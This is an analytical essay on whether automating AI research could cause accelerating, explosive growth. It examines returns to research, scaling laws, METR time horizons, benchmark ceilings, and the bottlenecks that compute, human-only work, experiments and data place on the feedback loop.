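Suppose a project needs equal amounts of 100 tasks, none of which can substitute for another, and AI can do 90 of them. The human researchers can then concentrate on the other ten. That makes research at most ten times as fast, even if AI does its 90 tasks instantly and at no cost. This limit rises only when AI learns to do some of the remaining tasks, not when it becomes more efficient at the ones it already does.

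Greater capability alone also can't keep growth accelerating. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same computers are spread over more work. If those computers can do as much work as 1,000 human researchers, total research can never exceed what 1,000 people and the existing staff could do, even if AI can do every task. Growth can keep accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

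Doubling cumulative research must therefore more than double efficiency, which means r must be above 1. It must also more than double the limit that human-only tasks place on research.

Tadepalli measures efficiency by the computing power needed to *run* a model at a fixed standard, because this determines how many AI researchers the same computers can support. Most earlier estimates used the computing power needed for training. Tadepalli combines four sources and estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading AI laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. As continuous rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 1.07.

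Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates an AI system's capability from its time horizon. This is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the system completes with 50% probability. The evaluation organisation METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He also assumes that more work on one task can partly make up for less on another.

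With these figures, each doubling of cumulative research raises the human limit about 11-fold, far more than the twofold rise the condition requires. The estimate is weakly supported, though, because it depends on how common long tasks are, and only 15 of the 96 tasks behind it took people more than four hours. Even so, capability would have to improve much more slowly than estimated to become the main obstacle.

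### Why 49% is not a probability

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with every input drawn at random from a plausible range. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not in 37%, the reverse happened in 7%, and neither improved fast enough in the remaining 7%.

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Since the central estimate of r is so close to 1, roughly half the draws are bound to fall on each side of the threshold. The result is also sensitive to how the evidence is weighted. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the decline in the cost of running models and a sixth to each of the other three sources. Giving all four equal weight would lower r to 0.92, and about 42% of draws would then meet the efficiency condition, compared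 with 56% in the paper. Using only the cost of running models would raise r to 1.36 and the share to about 74%.

The model also leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which could slow research, and it never reaches full automation. It treats an AI with better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue as only a more efficient worker on that task, so it may understate what such an AI could achieve.

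The simulations are more useful for identifying which measurements matter. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

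The word "explosion" is also misleading when r is this close to the threshold. If AI did all the research on fixed computing power, each doubling of efficiency would take about 4% less time than the last at an r of 1.07, and about 1% more at an r of 0.99. Ten doublings would take 8.2 times as long as the first doubling at 1.07, and 10.3 times as long at 0.99. The two cases would be hard to distinguish after only a few doublings.

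### Disputed measurements of effort and efficiency

Estimates of r are only as accurate as the growth rates used to calculate them, and researchers disagree about those rates. The table shows r recalculated with alternative figures that Tadepalli reports, with one input changed at a time.

| Data used | Efficiency growth (continuous yearly rate) | Effort growth (continuous yearly rate) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
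| Tadepalli's main estimate | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Effort: research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 0.92 | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| Effort: laboratory staff and computing power for experiments | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Efficiency: cost of running open models | 1.17 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| Efficiency: computing power for training language models | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.15 |
| Efficiency: only gains that are the same at every scale | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

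Headcount is a crude measure of research effort. Laboratories use ideas from universities and other companies, so counting only their own staff leaves out some of the work behind their progress. Staff across the sector have grown by only about 23% a year, and using that figure quadruples r. But it probably overcorrects, because many people in the sector do nothing to improve the leading models. New employees may also be less experienced than earlier ones, in which case headcount overstates the growth in effort. Bloom and colleagues' method of dividing spending by pay would partly correct for this.

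The staff figures and efficiency estimates also cover different periods. The staff figures begin in late 2022, but three of Tadepalli's four efficiency estimates mostly cover the decade before that. If staff grew more slowly in that decade, dividing the decade's efficiency gains by the recent growth in staff understates r.

Computing power creates the opposite problem, because past researchers had more of it every year for experiments, and some of the progress credited to them may be due to their equipment. Ho and Whitfill count computing power as part of research effort and give it about two thirds of the weight. With their measure of effort, Tadepalli's r falls to 0.80. Forethought adds that each increase in computing power may have made a new set of easy discoveries available, because some methods work only at large scale. If computing power stayed fixed, no more easy discoveries would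 become available this way.

The lowest estimate of efficiency progress suggests that this effect is large. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but found that a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Only a factor of about 2.6, or roughly 9% a year, was independent of scale.

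If only those gains counted, r would be about 0.10, and AI research would have a flatter learning curve than a factory. That figure is too low for a self-improvement loop, because AI researchers with fixed computing power could still look for methods that work well at their current scale. But the usual estimates are too high, because they include gains that came from moving to larger scales. A suitable value probably lies in between, and the range is wide enough that r could easily be above or below 1.

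The cost of *running* models is more relevant to the self-improvement loop, but it is hard to measure. The price of reaching a fixed score has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Those declines partly reflect better hardware, changes in pricing, and heavier spending on training to make models cheaper to run. In another study, Gundlach and colleagues allowed for hardware and estimated the software gain at about 3.2-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science questions. That estimate comes from a small number of openly available models over less than two years, and its 90% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

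Even an accurate value of r would describe only the past. Thorstad warns that a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. A constant r already allows for such a decline, so this argument supports a slowdown in growth only if r is below the threshold or falls below it later. Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to how efficient software on a given computer can become. It sees no reason to expect the first AI systems able to do all AI research to be close to that limit, but nobody has measured how much room for improvement remains.

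## AI models' own learning curves, and how the yardstick changes them

Training an AI model also has a learning curve, with computing power in place of practice, and that curve is flatter than almost any factory's. AI has still improved quickly by many measures, partly because developers have kept multiplying the computing power and partly because the same progress can look slow on one scale and exponential on another.

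### What more computing power buys

A language model trains by predicting the next piece of a text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls roughly as a power law:

loss = E + a × C^(−b)

Here C is the computing power (compute) used in training, b is the learning exponent and a is a constant. E is a floor no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers call formulas of this kind scaling laws.

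Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known scaling laws for language models in January 2020. According to KubeDojo's history *The Scaling Laws*, their power laws held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues left out the floor and found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, so ten times as much compute cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The progress ratio is 97%, compared with 80% for a typical factory.

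Their graphs look more encouraging than this because the axes are logarithmic. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that such axes make the loss seem to fall steadily towards very low levels without diminishing returns. Theorists had often expected steeper curves. According to Epoch AI's *Scaling laws literature review*, they predicted an exponent of 1/2 or 1 for training data, which means that ten times as much data would remove 68% or 90% of the loss above the floor.

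In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text. Their model, with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), outperformed one with 280 billion that had used about as much compute. This was a large gain in algorithmic efficiency, but even with this improvement, each additional unit of compute helped less than the one before.

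The size of the gain depends on the units, even for the same predictions. A loss of 3 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely continuations. Cutting the loss by 11% lowers that number to about 14.5, a drop of 28%.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

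R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, M is 10,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), and B is 1.

| GPU-hours | Success rate | Points gained since the previous row | Points per extra 1,000 GPU-hours |
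|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | | |
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 16.4 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 16.4 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 3.2 | 0.004 |

On a logarithmic scale, this model seems to improve slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, but its gains per GPU-hour shrink from the start. Acceleration in the middle of such a graph is therefore not evidence that learning compounds.

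It is also hard to tell where the ceiling lies, or whether there is one below 100%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and on mathematics and code together, then compared two formulas on five benchmarks. One formula was S-shaped, and the other added a fixed number of points for each tenfold rise in compute. Both fitted the observed results well, although they predict very different scores at much higher levels of compute.

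### Were diminishing returns a surprise?

The writer Gwern argues in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that returns to scaling have always diminished, so people who announce that scaling has hit diminishing returns should mean that models do worse than the known power laws predict. The history of GPT-3 supports this. KubeDojo notes that OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 cited the scaling laws as part of the case for building so large a model, so OpenAI already knew the gains were shrinking when it paid for them.

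Gwern's reply answers people who present a flattening curve as news, but it does not refute the sceptics' second premise, because Gwern agrees that each further unit of compute brings a smaller improvement. Forecasts built on scaling laws predict steady progress only as long as compute keeps multiplying. If compute grows fourfold a year, an exponent of 0.05 means that loss falls by about 7% a year.

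*Humanity in the Age of AI* treats the smoothness of this progress as evidence against self-improvement. It plots an "observed" loss from 2012 to 2025 and notes that the line never bends. But the line was calculated from compute growth and Kaplan's power law, not from measured losses. Steady growth in a fixed power law always produces a smooth line, so the graph would look the same even if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

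### Tests with a maximum score

*Humanity in the Age of AI* also uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The yearly gain in the best score fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while the paper's figure for yearly spending rose from $52 billion to $250 billion. The paper interprets this as diminishing returns on research.

The inference fails because no model can score above 100%. Suppose the first gain took the best score from 44% to about 60%, and the second took it from 88% to about 92%. The second gain was less than a quarter as large in points, but both removed about the same share of the remaining errors (29% and 30%). A model that scores 88% couldn't gain 16.1 points whatever its developers had discovered, and any mistakes in the answer key would lower the maximum score further.

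Because of this ceiling effect, once the best models score near the maximum, we can't tell from their scores whether progress has slowed, continued or accelerated.

### Small gains in accuracy and longer tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that small gains in accuracy can be worth a great deal because useful work has many steps. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. It then completes H steps with probability p^H. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is

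H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table sets s to 50%.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it makes the longest task the model can manage ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues also show that task length can double at regular intervals while gains in accuracy keep shrinking.

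The argument is right about tests with a maximum score, but it doesn't turn diminishing returns into compounding. For accurate models, the task length H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so it doubles whenever the error rate halves. If the error rate fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.05, task length would rise in proportion to compute to the power 0.05, and doubling it would take about a million times as much compute. Task length grows exponentially only if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, and each halving requires more compute or some other input.

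Errors are not independent either, as an experiment by Sinha and colleagues showed. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

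To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. With a record free of errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, so length alone reduced accuracy. The more errors they planted in the record, the further accuracy fell. Larger models had the same weakness. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it, and the best of those in 2025, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. The formula was therefore too optimistic for the earlier models. It can also be too pessimistic, because a model that notices and corrects its mistakes can make many of them and still complete the task.

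A different kind of dependence appears in harder work, where repeated runs of the same task tend to end the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If every run had an even chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Most failures thus came from something the model could not do rather than from bad luck at some step, so making each step slightly more reliable would not fix them.

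### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures task length in human working time instead of steps. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For each AI system, it fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour time horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, not the AI's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

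The table shows the trend up to late 2025 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228.

| Models released | Time horizon doubles every | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The time horizon was 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4, an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. By early 2026, the suite had too few hard tasks to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This is another ceiling effect, but here the estimates became imprecise instead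 of levelling off.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

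The time horizon has at least compounded over calendar time. METR found that an exponential described models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and also better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. The doubling times in the table suggest that growth then sped up. The latest figure, 110 days, comes from a different suite, but it is no shorter than the 89 days measured from 2024. The evidence therefore fits a single speed-up better than continuing acceleration.

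*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, links the faster pace to RL and predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. This is reasonable, because a share that starts small can grow quickly only for a while. The November figure does not yet show a return to doubling every six or seven months.

### Criticisms of the trend

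The choice of tasks affects the trend. When METR changed its suite, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. One complaint in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, is that the suite is three benchmarks joined together. By that account, models up to GPT-4 had saturated the easiest one and models up to GPT-5 the next, so the trend compares progress on different kinds of work.

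In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate the shape of the relationship between difficulty and human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

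This weakens the evidence for acceleration, since models crossed the easy stretch after 2023, but it probably doesn't explain all the speed. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, both had time horizons above 30 minutes. The time horizon grew 5.3-fold between them, doubling about every 113 days. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but fast growth seems to have continued on the harder stretch.

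Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no successful attempts. Time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR had overestimated every human time by the same factor, all the time horizons would be too long but would still double just as often. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

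The time horizon can also grow toward infinity while ability improves only modestly, so such growth does not prove an intelligence explosion. People, like models, fail more often at longer tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, another LessWrong discussion, compares how quickly success declines with task length for models and for people, and argues that the two rates had become about equal by Claude Opus 4.5. If a model starts ahead of people on short tasks and its success declines no faster than theirs, people do not overtake it at any length, and its horizon relative to them is infinite. In Sinha and colleagues' formula, raising accuracy from 99% to 100% likewise takes the horizon from 69 steps to infinity.

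### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks to avoid the ceiling of any single one. Epoch assumes that each model has one underlying ability and each benchmark has a difficulty, and estimates both from the scores of many models. When the best models reach the top of an old benchmark, harder ones can still separate them. The index covers a wider range of work than METR's tasks, but its points have no everyday meaning, unlike METR's hours of skilled work.

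As with chess ratings, linear growth on the ECI can correspond to exponential growth on another scale. If each extra point multiplies the time horizon by a constant factor, a steady gain in points gives a constant doubling time, and gaining points twice as fast halves that doubling time.

That sort of speed-up may have happened at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that the company's progress on its in-house version of the ECI was about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as over the previous twelve months. Her source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

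The result depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. When Anthropic's internal models are included, the estimated pace is about 1.9 times the earlier one. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case. Still, METR's original task suite could hardly have detected such a change, because by then the best models were too capable for it to measure well.

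### The measure that matters for self-improvement

Researchers cannot tell from a capability score alone whether growth will accelerate. In the equations for the feedback loop, growth accelerates if the learning exponent b times the reinvestment exponent m is above 1. If researchers replaced their measure of performance with its square, b would double and progress would look faster. But a given percentage gain on the new scale would speed up research only half as strongly, so m would halve and the product would stay the same.

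A time horizon that doubles every few months therefore implies acceleration only if the ability to do longer tasks makes research much faster. If it adds little, m is small and the loop is weak, even if the graph is steep. Loss can mislead too, because progress looks slow but a small improvement might make a model far more useful. The relevant measure for self-improvement is how much useful research AI gets done.

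Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the loop this way: a higher ECI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which raises the ECI again. He concludes from the Anthropic findings that the first link, from the ECI to labour, is stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in the ECI came with a large rise in labour.

Records of AI at work inside laboratories are closer to the right measure than public benchmarks, and they show weaker performance. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% success. Those inferred from the ECI were 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI observed on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements. The direction is more certain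 because, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI also found that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite.

One likely reason is that RL works best where a computer can check the answer, while research often requires judgement about what is worth doing. METR's November update included tasks that require such judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But expert ratings have no natural unit in which to count doublings, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard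 to establish.

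## Compute, human work and time as limits on the feedback loop

The sceptics' fourth premise is that nothing in the feedback loop from AI to AI research makes up for falling gains. Estimates of the returns to research, r, don't settle whether the loop is strong enough to do so, and they come from a period when developers' staff, computing power and data grew every year. In a loop that runs on software alone, only AI labour grows quickly, so a shortage of another input could stall it.

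Some shortages would only slow the loop. If every step takes twice as long, the starting rate k falls by half, but growth can still accelerate. A shortage that makes extra AI labour less and less useful is more serious, because it lowers the reinvestment exponent m and can end the acceleration.

### Work that only people can do

Suppose AI makes 90% of research 100 times faster, while the other 10% takes people as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days now needs 10 days of human work and 0.9 days of AI work, so research as a whole becomes only about 9 times faster. Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law.

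| Speed of the AI's 90% | Speed of research as a whole | Gain from doubling the AI's speed again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 82% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 31% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.4% |

If the AI's speed rises in proportion to software efficiency, m falls from 0.9 at the start to 0.47 when the AI is 10 times as fast and 0.08 when it is 100 times as fast. If r is 1.5, growth accelerates only until the AI reaches about 4.5 times its starting speed.

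*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. The same can happen inside the software. If two necessary processes each use half of a model's computing power, and AI makes one of them need 100 times less, the total falls by just under half.

As in Tadepalli's model, the limit rises only if AI takes over more of the work. Raising AI's share from 90% to 99% raises the limit from 10 times to 100 times. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy and finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

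### Lossy self-improvement

In his Interconnects essay on lossy self-improvement, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives the fullest practical account of why the loop might lose efficiency.

Lambert's first reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss on a test set, but a better number often doesn't make the model more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together in one model. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searches for better model designs, but AutoML never changed how he worked.

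This describes AI systems that are not yet strong researchers well, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can become strong researchers. Developers can check whether a research idea eventually improved a model, at least at small scale, and train AI on the result. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that AI companies have unrestricted access to their own research, so they can study where AI fails at it and design training tasks to address those failures. It is uncertain whether judgement learned in small experiments would carry over to large ones.

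Lambert's second reason, and in his view the biggest, is that extra agents add less and less. A researcher can gain a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Agents built on the same model also tend to produce the same ideas. AI could assign the tasks instead, but Lambert expects it to run into the same problem.

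He also points out that people will keep deciding which projects get computing power. He considers this a minor friction, and it would probably shrink if AI research succeeded, because more efficient models would save some of the computing power that the research had used.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, generalizes the problem of too many agents, arguing that only so many researchers can do useful work at once. In the Jones equation, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor however many there already are, which Trammell finds implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

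Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools that raise this limit, such as software that lets a team of AI agents divide up a project. If these tools improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the limit makes no difference. If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, growth accelerates less sharply. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

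Nobody knows which of these cases applies to AI research. New copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share their code and records, so they should be much easier to coordinate than people. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, after which further gains would again depend on better tools.

### Experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, often by training models. If the number of researchers multiplies while the stock of computers stays the same, each has less computing power for experiments. The loop can continue only if more thought can make up for fewer experiments, for example by helping researchers choose the most informative ones.

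Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, and a laboratory responds by using 2% more of it per researcher, σ is 2.

The table shows how much research output rises if labour multiplies and computing power stays fixed. It uses the standard formula for a constant σ and gives the two inputs equal weight.

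| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | about 3,200 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, computing power is a bottleneck, and output has a ceiling no matter how much labour is added. (The 90% example uses the same formula, with σ = 0.5 and weights of 10% and 90%.) Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that software growth can then accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. This would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which they find implausible.

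To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated each company's staff numbers, pay, computing prices and computing power for research. They then measured how much more computing power the companies used per employee as pay rose relative to the price of computing. They got a σ of 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for computing power.

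But larger models may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu also measured research computing power by the number of full-size experiments it could support, each using as much computing power as training the company's leading models. With this measure, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more full-size experiments.

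The same history can produce both answers. Suppose that computing power becomes 10 times cheaper relative to pay, and a laboratory responds by using 100 times as much per researcher. It seems to have reacted strongly to the price, with a σ of 2. But suppose that its leading model also takes 100 times as much computing power to train as before. Each full-size experiment then costs 10 times as much relative to pay, and the number per researcher is unchanged. Measured by experiments, σ is zero, because the laboratory did not cut back on them as they became more expensive.

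The estimate based on full-size experiments relies on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with final training runs using only 10% of the computing power for research and development. An error in the ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

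The estimate based on raw computing power is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when computing prices are calculated differently. We therefore can't tell from the study whether experiments would stall the loop, but it shows that the answer depends heavily on whether useful experiments must grow along with the leading models.

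Laboratories could get around the limit by learning more from small experiments. A laboratory that can draw reliable conclusions from tests a thousandth of full size can run 1,000 times as many. But this fixed advantage raises output only once, and Whitfill and Wu note that it does not change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

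### Methods that need a larger scale

Small tests are least reliable for methods that work better at larger scales, and AI's largest gains in efficiency may have come from such methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that most of the innovations they tested in small language models improved efficiency less than twofold, and that these gains did not seem to depend on scale.

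The main exception was the move from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the two curves, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer has an advantage of about 77 times for the leading models of 2017. They estimate that even an early kind of Transformer would have an advantage of about 352 times for those of 2023.

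They estimate that efficiency improved 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. (The very low estimate of r is based on the 6,930-fold figure from an earlier version of the study.) On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain comes from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both help more at larger scales. For small models, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

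Some of what looks like a steady flow of discoveries is growth in computing power, which has risen about 4.1-fold a year for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of modern Transformers that differ only in the computing power used to train them. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a slightly older kind of Transformer. The gain relative to LSTMs would stop if computing power stopped growing.

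Forethought accepts that this effect could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion. It suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r. Even the highest central estimate of r for AI software, 1.89 for language models, would then fall to about 0.95.

Halving r may be too pessimistic, because another design as good as the Transformer would immediately bring its full advantage at today's scale. AI researchers would miss only the further gains from training ever larger models. The estimates for 2023 also extrapolate far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model of 2022.

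But limited computing power could make such designs harder to find. A design that is much better at large scale may look no better than existing ones in a small test, or even worse, so researchers might reject it.

### Data

Another explanation for past gains in efficiency is that developers found better training data (Millidge, 2025, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*). The Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of artificial text designed to teach the skills that benchmarks measure.

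Millidge had no detailed evidence for the idea and proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on both old and new data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of this experiment with public model designs and data sets from 2019 to 2025, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing power needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

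These results come from small models, which may benefit more from carefully chosen data than large ones do. Patel and Han also think that better models helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, which their experiment could not measure. The measured gain from better data also depends on how models are evaluated. Gundlach and colleagues put that gain at no more than about threefold, but their estimate is highly uncertain, and they evaluated their own models by how well they predicted text. Data chosen to teach useful skills can raise benchmark scores without making a model much better at predicting ordinary web pages.

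Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests two compatible explanations for software progress: most of it might be due to better data, and much of the measured gain might come from a few methods that work best at large scale.

If better data was the main source of progress, the loop could slow down when good human data runs out. Most of the data sets in Patel and Han's experiment were drawn from the same collection of web pages, and developers can improve a fixed collection only so far. Developers can also pay experts to write solutions and demonstrations, but once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce its own training data.

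Forethought describes a further problem it calls a paradigm tax. Today's models understand the Transformer partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. No such literature would exist for a method that AI had just invented, so an AI that matches human researchers on today's methods could still fall behind them on its own inventions.

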